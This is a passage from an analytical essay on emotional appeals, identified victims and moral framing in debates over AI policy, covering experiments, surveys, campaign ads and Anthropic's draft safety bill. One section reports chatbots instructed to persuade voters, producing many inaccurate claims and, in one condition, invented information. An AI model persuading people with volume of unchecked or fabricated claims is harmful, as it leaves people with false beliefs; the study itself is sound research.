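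Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

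The table shows the changes that the existential-risk headlines produced. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance even if there were no real effects.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
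|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about existential harm made people take that harm more seriously, but did not reliably make them take immediate harm less seriously. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harm is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the corrected significance threshold and did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. In one case, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Throughout, respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

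These results also help to interpret the Seismic ranking, in which last place does not mean no effect. Messages about extinction can raise concern about extinction even if people who must choose would rather act on something else.

Rating scales can reveal only so much about distraction. A person can rate every danger on a list highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether catastrophe warnings affect funding, expertise and what regulators attend to. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. An experiment in which people read five headlines once does not reproduce that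 process well. The critics may be right about institutions, but they need evidence from budgets and hearing schedules, since the evidence so far goes against their claim about public concern.

### The missing experiments on people helped by AI

All the victims discussed so far are people AI has harmed or might harm. No published experiment seems to compare a story about one person AI has helped with statistics about the people it has helped. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about benefits come closest in subject, but they were about what AI can do, not about a particular patient.

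Two studies from health care are closely related. *Persuading Patients Using Rhetoric to Improve Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Sebastian, George and Jackson, 2023) compared appeals to credibility, emotion and logic as ways of getting patients to accept AI products, but an appeal to emotion need not involve a person whom the product has helped. *Investigating the Persuasive Effects of Testimonials* found that first-person testimonials made university students more willing to use online training in managing stress. In that study, hearing from someone who had been helped changed people's intentions, but the training was not AI, and deciding to try a course differs from deciding how a technology should be regulated.

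Researchers have tested only the emotional appeals made by supporters of restriction, so the experiments cannot show that emotional appeals in general favour restriction. Nor can they show that Joseph Coates's recovery would win as much support for AI as Raine's death wins for regulating it. It is also unknown how audiences respond when they hear both stories, as they usually do in a public debate. Bad news might outweigh good news, the two might cancel out, or listeners might discount both and ask for figures.

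An experiment on this would not be hard to design. Researchers could write four messages, each describing either a harm or a benefit of AI through either one person or statistics. They could then ask readers how concerned they are, whether they support a specific bill and how common they think the events are. If the effect of a victim and the effect of a beneficiary differed by a *d* of 0.1, the study would need a total of about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies.

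### The charity experiments on language models

Language models learn from human writing, including many charity appeals and news stories about single victims, so they might imitate people's response to Rokia, even if that response is weaker than psychologists once thought. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models in ten experiments adapted mainly from Small and colleagues and from Kogut and Ritov, and analyzed 51,955 usable answers from March and April 2026.

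In a typical prompt, the model played a donor in the Rokia experiment and could give up to $5 in whole dollars. In the basic experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a *d* of 0.22.

Raiyan points out that this is about twice the human average of 0.10 from Lee and Feeley. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because *d* measures a difference relative to how much answers vary. People differ widely in generosity, while a model often gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a difference of a few cents can produce a sizable *d*, as the results for individual models show.

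| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 showed a difference of five cents (*d* = −0.30), which was not statistically reliable. Other models showed large differences in opposite directions. Kimi K2.5 gave the identified child well over a dollar more and GPT-5.2 gave her 68 cents less, although a user might treat these products as interchangeable. Two further models gave the full five dollars every time, so the test could not detect any preference they might have.

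Raiyan argues that instruction tuning strengthens the effect. A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If raters like warm answers, tuning could teach a model to respond more strongly to an individual's story. The main evidence is a comparison of two versions of LLaMA 3 70B, which showed a *d* of 0.47 before tuning and 1.38 after. But the gap in dollars grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents, and *d* rose mostly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The dollar figures alone are weak support for the argument, although the five-dollar limit may have hidden a bigger change, since the tuned model always gave the child the maximum.

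DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, favored the statistical victims over the identified one. Prompting the models to reason had the opposite effect. When Raiyan told them to think step by step about the situation and the best use of the money, the pooled *d* rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Gifts to the identified child went up by 26 cents, and gifts to the statistical victims did not change.

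The proposed explanation is that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, so the reasoning elaborates on the child's plight. Nobody has yet checked this by analysing the reasoning. The kind of reasoning did matter, because the preference for the identified child disappeared (*d* = −0.05) when the models were asked about lives saved per dollar. This was mainly because gifts to the statistical victims rose from $2.83 to $3.23. In the original human experiment, by contrast, people who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia and did not give more to anyone else.

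Teaching the models about the identifiable victim effect did not reduce it. They described the effect correctly in 94.5% of cases when asked, but reading about it left their gifts to the identified child unchanged and reduced their gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents. Small and colleagues found the reverse pattern in people, although Raiyan says the two results closely match. Human donors who read the lesson gave less to Rokia, the identified child, and did not change their gifts to the statistical victims. In both studies, the lesson failed to increase gifts to the statistical victims.

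The models also differed from people in showing no singularity effect, because full details raised gifts to a group of eight at least as much as gifts to one victim. When the models had to divide five dollars between Rokia and a general fund, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, whereas Kogut and Ritov's students favoured the group when they had to choose. The models did show something like psychic numbing, since the average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million.

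All these figures call for caution. The money was imaginary, and a model has no use for money. The Rokia study was probably in the models' training data, so they may partly be repeating a published result. Raiyan also warns that the effect sizes may not hold for later models, and developers have already released successors to several of the models in the table. The safest finding is that, in the spring of 2026, whether a model favoured the single child or the millions depended on the model and on how the prompt told it to reason.

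### Facts and feeling in AI-written persuasion

A chatbot can also make the appeal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

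Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, to supply facts and evidence, or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and invites people to talk about their own experience.

Conversations in which the model was instructed to use information moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, which specified no method. The next-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points, so storytelling added at most 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on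 average.

The participants were persuaded by a large number of statements that looked like evidence, many of them false, so the result does not show that they were reasoning well. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate by Hackenburg and colleagues' measure. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 78% with the other instructions and 62% with the information instruction. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

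The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Listeners can still end up with false beliefs, because someone who hears twenty claims and checks none of them will remember some false ones.

The participants were paid and had agreed to a political conversation with a machine, and people who are free to leave may not sit through nine minutes of statistics. Still, the effects were fairly durable. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change remained after a month. The conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words from the same kind of model. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that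 AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

Emotion may still matter when the story is about the listener rather than a stranger such as Raine. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI tool to write what-if stories that brought a distant policy risk into their own lives. The risks then felt closer, even to people who disliked AI. In the first of two studies, changes in attitude were too small to distinguish from zero, but in the second, attitudes moved roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a standard deviation more than they did with a vignette. The results suggest that a chatbot might one day rely less on an identified victim, because it could make the user the victim in the story.

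### Asking a chatbot about policy

None of these experiments involved people asking a chatbot an ordinary question about AI policy. Raiyan's models divided up imaginary gifts, and Hackenburg's were instructed to persuade. A chatbot may give a more balanced answer when someone simply asks whether the law should keep chatbots away from teenagers. The studies do suggest where such an answer could go wrong.

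A user who begins with the story of one dead teenager may get different advice from one who begins with the number of teenagers who use chatbots. The size and direction of the difference could depend on the model. Telling the model to think carefully is an unreliable remedy, given how step-by-step instructions affected the gifts. Warning it about the identifiable victim effect is also unreliable. In Raiyan's tests, asking about the number of people affected and the good that each dollar would do worked better. For a chatbot bill, a user could ask how many young people each option would protect, how many it would cut off from help, and what evidence supports those estimates.

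Those questions call for figures, which were the weakest point of Hackenburg's models. A user who distrusts emotional stories and asks for facts may receive a long list of claims that is more persuasive but less accurate than a short answer. The base rate in the list might be for the wrong country or have no source. It therefore makes sense to ask for a few figures with their sources and look them up, and to ask separately for the best case against the chatbot's recommendation.

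## Surveys: do people judge AI's risks and benefits by a single feeling?

According to the affect heuristic, a single feeling shapes how people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology. If so, a story about one death that makes people worry about chatbots should also make AI seem less useful. Surveys in Germany find that people who see AI as more dangerous tend to see it as less useful. But other explanations predict the same pattern, and the experiments that come closest to isolating the cause were about older technologies such as nuclear power.

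### The original evidence

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier an activity or technology seemed to people, the less beneficial it seemed. This negative correlation was linked to people's overall opinion of the activity or technology.

This is puzzling, because dangerous activities should, if anything, be more useful than safe ones. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that societies tend to ban things that are very risky and bring little benefit. They proposed that people consult their feelings first and derive their ratings of both risk and benefit from them. But they also recognised a less emotional explanation, in which people calculate a net figure, for example by subtracting the medical benefits of X-rays before rating their risk.

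Hurrying people should make them calculate less and rely more on feeling. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. Half the students had only 5.2 seconds per item. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings, calculated for each item and then averaged, was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and +0.07 without it.

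The result fits the affect heuristic, but it is fragile. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference fell just short of significance. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students spent 101 seconds on their risk ratings and the others spent 127, a difference of about a second per item.

### Changing one side to move the other

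In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and checked whether their rating of the other changed. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a description of each and then rated them again. For example, some read that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or motors, which makes its benefits look smaller without mentioning danger.

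| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but learning that a technology had small benefits did not make people think it was more dangerous, even though they lowered their ratings of its benefits. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may stir more feeling than information about benefits, or that people know useless things are seldom very dangerous. No group read neutral text, so rating a technology a second time may also have lowered perceived risk slightly and hidden a small rise.

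This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read. It has also held up better in replication than the charity experiments. Still, it establishes only that beliefs about risk and benefit affect each other. Neither team showed that this happens through feeling. People may treat "risky" as another word for "bad", or they may infer one belief from the other. For example, someone who learns that nuclear power is more dangerous than they thought could sensibly conclude that the safeguards will reduce its benefits.

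### Seventy-one statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements of what AI might do within ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses" and "destroys many jobs". Each person rated a random 15 statements for risk to themselves, benefit (how useful the development would be), and value (whether it would be positive or negative overall). Across the 71 statements, average risk and benefit correlated at −0.52, risk and value at −0.80, and benefit and value at +0.90.

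The last two figures, though the most striking, are not evidence of a single feeling, because a person who carefully weighed benefits against risks would also reach a verdict that tracks both. The relevant figure is the correlation of −0.52, which is moderate. Its square, about 27%, is the share of variation that the two ratings have in common.

The ratings of some individual statements also don't fit the idea that people judge risk and benefit by a single feeling. On a scale from −100 to +100, respondents gave self-driving cars 36 for risk and 22 for benefit, so they thought them both risky and useful. They rated AI that creates valuable art as fairly safe (−11) and fairly useless (−38). They also rated "independently writes news" as riskier (50) than "destroys humanity" (42), although they considered the end of humanity much worse. Presumably many people were rating how likely each event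 was, since they expected AI to write news but not to kill everyone.

A rating of "risk" can therefore mean different things from one statement to the next. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, argues that researchers learn little from a general risk rating in surveys of this kind unless they also ask what people are afraid of.

The choice of statements could have produced part of the negative correlation. Many of them describe outcomes rather than technologies, and outcomes such as "is misused by criminals" and "improves our health" are harmful or beneficial by definition. Someone who understood the questions could rate the first as risky and useless and the second as safe and useful without relying on a feeling.

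Brauner and colleagues raise a subtler problem, Berkson's paradox. Suppose risk and benefit are unrelated across all possible uses of AI, but researchers list only uses that seem risky or useful. The list will leave out uses that are neither, such as choosing the background colour of a slide. Any listed use that isn't risky must therefore be useful, and this alone creates a negative correlation between risk and benefit.

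### Differences between topics and differences between people

Brauner and colleagues reply that they found a similar pattern when they compared people instead of topics. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate medical diagnosis as useful and safe, and mass surveillance as useless and dangerous. Risk and benefit are then perfectly negatively correlated across the two topics, but Anna and Ben do not differ. Now suppose Clara rates every use of AI as dangerous and useless, while David rates every use as safe and useful. Risk and benefit are then perfectly negatively correlated across people, but the topics do not differ.

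The gap can be large in real data. Among Finucane's unhurried students, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.75 across the average ratings of the 23 items, compared with −0.12 across people judging the same item. A survey that reports only the correlation across averages can make individuals seem to confuse risk with benefit much more than they do.

In the German survey, the correlation across people was −0.64, and the choice of statements is a poor explanation for it. Each person saw a different random 15 statements, so some will have looked gloomier than they are because they drew grim ones, but this should average out to a modest effect. Brauner and colleagues later gave the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and compared the two groups' answers in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025).

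The published correlations allow a rough test of the strictest version of the theory. If one feeling produced both the risk and the benefit ratings, and the value rating measured that feeling, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with value. The bottom row of the table gives that product.

| Correlation | Public, across topics | Public, across people | Experts, across topics | Experts, across people |
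|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and value | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Benefit and value | +0.90 | +0.87 | +0.90 | +0.71 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.64 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Risk and benefit, if a single feeling explained both | −0.72 | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.30 |

Across topics, the actual correlation between how risky and how useful people find AI is clearly weaker in both groups than a single feeling would produce. People distinguish between AI's uses and see some as both risky and useful. Across people, the correlation is almost exactly what a single feeling would produce, and whether someone is generally for or against AI seems to account for nearly all of it.

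That general attitude might be a feeling, but it could just as well be a belief based on experience. A person whose chatbot usually gives good answers has reason to rate AI as more useful and less dangerous than someone whose chatbot keeps making things up would. Either explanation would account for why older respondents saw more risk and less benefit, and why people who felt able to use AI saw the reverse.

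### Experts and the public

The experts saw less risk in AI than the public did (19 against 35 on average) and more benefit (15 against −5). Brauner and colleagues also estimated the weight each group gave to risk, measured as how much the overall value falls as perceived risk rises, with perceived benefit held constant. Across topics, the weight was almost the same for experts (−0.48) and the public (−0.50), but across people, experts gave risk less weight (−0.20) than the public did (−0.36).

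When experts compare one use of AI with another, seeing more danger in a use lowers their opinion of it about as much as it does for the public. But experts who see more danger in AI than their colleagues do are not much more negative about it overall, whereas members of the public who see more danger than other people do usually are. Experts may be better at separating their judgement of AI's dangers from their overall opinion of it. People who strongly dislike AI may also rarely make a career of studying it, and a group without them would show weaker correlations regardless of what its members knew. The 119 experts rated 15 statements each, so only about 25 rated any one statement, and their ratings of particular topics are imprecise.

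The experts' optimism, like the public's pessimism, may come from a single feeling. Experts rated self-driving cars as both safer and more useful than the public did, which could reflect knowledge of the cars, fondness for them, or both.

### Health chatbots seem both useful and risky

A more recent survey fits the single-feeling account much less well. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine consulting a chatbot about a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Participants then rated their agreement with lists of possible benefits, such as that the chatbot can answer an unlimited number of questions, and risks, such as that it could leak private information. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 3.65 for benefits and 3.54 for risks.

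Two fairly high averages do not by themselves refute the affect heuristic, because everyone could rate both risks and benefits above the midpoint while those who saw the most risk still saw the least benefit. Beets and colleagues do not give the correlation between perceived risks and benefits, but their other results suggest that it was small. They estimated how strongly each predicted willingness to use the chatbot, first separately and then together. If the two were strongly correlated, each should have lost some predictive strength when the other was taken into account. Instead, the figure for benefits stayed at 0.51 and the figure for risks went from −0.14 to −0.16.

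Judgements of risk and benefit also seemed to have different sources. Left-wing voters and people with more education saw greater risks, but neither group differed reliably in the benefits they saw. People who had never used a chatbot saw fewer benefits but not reliably more risks. A single feeling should have moved the two ratings in opposite directions, as age did in the German survey.

The form of the questions may explain part of the contrast. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would have raised both scores in the Dutch survey and hidden a negative correlation. The German respondents gave quick verdicts on very short statements, a method that Brauner and colleagues accept will capture gut reactions more than careful thought. Perhaps people rely on a general feeling when the question is vague, but not when they are given specific benefits and risks.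 That would be encouraging for public debate, but comparing two surveys that asked different questions in different countries can't establish it.

### What one death or one cure should do

To find out whether feeling is the cause, researchers need to change the feeling without changing the relevant information. Efendic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's estimates of risk. An experiment on AI could do something similar and measure the feeling along with the ratings of risk and benefit. It could also ask some participants to rate the total benefits without subtracting the risks, which would show whether the other participants had been subtracting them.

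Stories about individuals suit this design because they are emotional and usually concern only AI's risks or only its benefits. If the affect heuristic holds, people who read the account Adam Raine's parents give of his death should become less confident that AI will improve medicine, even though the account contains no information about whether AI can find new treatments. Likewise, people who read about Joseph Coates's recovery should become less worried that chatbots are dangerous for teenagers, even though his recovery is no evidence that they are safe.

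In the replication, news of high risk lowered perceived benefit by about a point, while news of high benefit lowered perceived risk by about 0.6 points. If stories about AI work in the same way, a story about a death would lower AI's perceived benefit more than a story about a cure would lower its perceived risk, which would favour those who want restrictions. But Efendic and colleagues used general descriptions of a technology, and the charity experiments give little reason to expect that a named person would add much to the effect.

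In the original experiments, information about the risks of nuclear power changed opinions about its benefits. Here, the feeling raised by a story about a chatbot would have to change opinions about a medical tool, merely because people call both of them AI. If the story had no effect, that might mean only that people judge the two products separately. Researchers would therefore need to ask about the benefits of chatbots as well as those of medical AI.

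None of these studies tests the prediction. Brauner and colleagues did not tell participants a story, and Efendic and colleagues did not ask about AI. Ward's experiment used stories about people AI had harmed, but its reported result concerns worry about AI's risks, which the stories were already about, rather than views of its benefits.

A proper test would need at least three stories of equal length: a death involving a chatbot, a cure involving AI, and an equally sad death unrelated to technology. The third would show whether any change in people's judgments came from feelings about AI or just from sadness. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because some of the spillover between judgments of risk and benefit might be reasonable. If a story reveals that a company ignored warnings about its chatbot, readers have grounds to trust that company's medical products less,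 regardless of their feelings.

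## News, advertising and draft laws: how AI is framed in moral terms

Most people encounter arguments about AI in news reports, campaign advertisements and coverage of proposed laws, and many of these make a moral point without telling anyone's story. North American newspapers warn about AI more often than newspapers in China, India and the Middle East do, but they also seem gloomier about other subjects. Campaign groups with money from the AI industry often run advertisements that never mention AI. In October 2026, headlines about a draft law focused on a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, although the strongest objections were to other provisions.

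### Arguing in the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values that the audience holds, even if the speaker holds it because of different values. It draws on moral foundations theory, according to which American liberals judge issues mostly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Someone who wants limits on chatbots might tell liberals that companies exploit lonely children and tell conservatives that companies undermine parents. An opponent of limits might tell liberals that AI tutors will help poor children catch up and tell conservatives that America must not fall behind China.

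The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer did much of the early research. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013) found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading about filth and contamination, which appeals to purity, than after reading about harm to nature. *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) found that conservatives were more supportive of universal health insurance when the argument was that uninsured people spread disease. Feinberg and Willer also found that people rarely argue this way unprompted. Only 9% of liberals appealed to conservative values when asked to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 8% of conservatives appealed to liberal values when asked to persuade liberals to support making English the official language.

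These experiments changed more than the moral value the message appealed to. A conservative who reads that uninsured people spread disease also learns that the policy might protect their own health, which they would not learn from an argument about fairness. Self-interest could therefore explain the result just as well as purity does. Participants also read only one side and gave their opinions immediately.

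In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiment, by contrast, chatbots that recast issues in the listener's values were less persuasive than chatbots with no prescribed method. Reframing may still have had some effect, and it may be more persuasive than an argument that appeals to values the audience rejects, which is the comparison Feinberg and Willer usually made. Nobody seems to have tested reframing on an AI bill, and the Seismic survey ranked topics such as jobs and children, not values.

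One survey suggests which moral considerations matter to people when they think about AI. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, including having a romantic relationship with a robot and letting AI set criminal sentences. Each person saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied to each (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and rated how acceptable it was. Averaged across people, these answers about the five qualities predicted very accurately which uses the public would accept.

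Dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability can be objectionable even when nobody gets hurt. A campaigner could therefore attack a chatbot that poses as a therapist without finding a patient it has harmed. However, people who already dislike a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list, so the survey does not establish that calling something dishonest would turn people against it. Differences between uses accounted for about 37% of the variation in acceptability ratings, so, as in the German survey of risks and benefits, people were not simply for or against AI.

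### The lessons of news stories

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the values that newspapers attach to AI. They collected 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, of which 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were about something else, and served as a comparison.

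Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the moral of each article in one sentence, as if the article were a fable. They then reduced the sentence to a few keywords. A report on a biased hiring program, for example, might yield "companies should test their systems before relying on them", with the keywords "responsibility" and "fairness". Piper and Pearman classed 13 keywords as cautionary, including "risk", "privacy" and "accountability", and ten as innovative, including "progress", "growth" and "efficiency".

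In a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. But the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only loosely. The cautionary list is also broad and includes "trust" and "security", so an article praising a bank's new fraud detector could count as cautionary.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to contain at least one cautionary keyword. Words such as "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were especially characteristic of the North American articles, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman accounted for whether each article was positive, neutral or negative, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper.

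They conclude that the caution largely reflects a general negativity in North American news rather than a special concern about AI. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points is weak evidence for this, because the adjustment used each article's own tone, which, according to the published prompts, the models judged by how the story presented AI. An article that warns about AI will usually present it negatively, so comparing only articles with the same tone removes much of the caution, whatever its cause.

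The comparison articles are better evidence. In North America, about 41% of them were negative, compared with 33% of the articles about AI. In the other regions, 15% to 25% of the comparison articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% of those about AI. If these ratings are right, North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects. But the comparison articles came from a search for "AI" and often mentioned it in passing. If the models used the published prompts for these articles too, the ratings may reflect the tone of those passing mentions rather than the general tone of the news.

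Within North America, coverage was more positive about AI in health care, finance and computer chips, and more negative about AI in politics, entertainment and law. The study did not record whether an article was about a particular person, so it cannot show how often journalists use identified victims or grateful patients. It covers articles only up to 9 September 2024, almost a year before newspapers reported Adam Raine's death. Reporters have since had many more chatbot deaths, hacking incidents and scientific discoveries to write about, so the balance of positive and negative coverage may have changed in any of the four regions.

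### Campaign advertisements that leave AI out

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums for their own election spending. Two rival networks of them had formed around AI, but their advertisements often did not mention the technology.

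Leading the Future opposes regulation that it thinks would constrain innovation. Its $125 million came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, including Marc Andreessen. Public First Action wants safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The group is a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, so it may have raised more.

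| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Against rules that constrain AI innovation | For AI safety rules |
| Funding reported | $125 million | $40 million |
| Paid to its group for Democrats | $20 million (Think Big) | $15.4 million (Jobs and Democracy) |
| Paid to its group for Republicans | $20 million (American Mission) | $7.9 million (Defending Our Values) |

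Both networks supported candidates from both parties with opposite messages about Donald Trump. With money from Leading the Future, one group praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's groups did the same for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

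This looks like moral reframing, since each audience heard about values it already held. But moral reframing gives people a reason to support a policy, whereas these advertisements gave them a reason to support a candidate and left out the policy the sponsor cared about. A voter could help elect an opponent of AI regulation without having thought about the issue, so neither network can treat a candidate's victory as evidence that the public shares its view of AI.

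Koltai notes that distrust of AI is common among voters of both parties. That might explain why Leading the Future avoided the subject, but the same distrust should have encouraged Public First Action to bring it up. Perhaps both decided that voters cared more about Trump. The omission shows that people who want to influence AI policy don't always need an argument about AI, emotional or otherwise. We can't tell from the advertisements' content how much they changed the results.

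### Taboo trade-offs

While funding one side of this contest, Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI law. The reaction resembled one that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied decades earlier. Many people find it offensive even to consider a taboo trade-off, which weighs something they hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated at length, even if he saved Johnny. When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, long deliberation made him look better. Tetlock and colleagues called the second choice a tragic trade-off because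 it sets one sacred value against another.

Any government that puts a value on statistical lives routinely makes taboo trade-offs. The million dollars in Tetlock's story could also have paid for equipment or doctors to save other patients. Described that way, the administrator's choice is closer to a tragic trade-off, though the other patients are not identified. People may therefore resent a calculation partly because of how it is described.

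A law may allow the government to act when more than 50 lives or a billion dollars are at risk. Either risk is sufficient by itself, and the law does not put a price on lives or allow anyone to exchange them for money. But the first threshold can make it sound as if 50 deaths are acceptable, and readers may be tempted to divide the billion dollars by 50 and get a price of $20 million per person.

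### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026, relying on three people who knew about the company's lobbying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) noted. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control.

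The number soon made headlines on the left and the right. One of the harshest was Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), which came from The Lever, another left-wing outlet. The British left-wing site Novara Media also led with the number in *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). So did Kyrylenko (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, written for the conservative magazine The New American. In Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics accused technology companies of deciding acceptable body counts and monetising human life. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company known for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself.

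"Free kills" is misleading. The threshold concerns the harm a model might do, so a court could block the model before anyone died. Falling below the threshold also does not make a death lawful or free a company from paying damages. But the phrase does point to a real gap, because the government could not use this power to stop a model that was almost certain to kill 40 people.

California had already adopted the same numbers. SB 53, a state law enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's in its Advanced AI Framework, a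 set of proposals for governments, so the number in the draft did not originate with the company.

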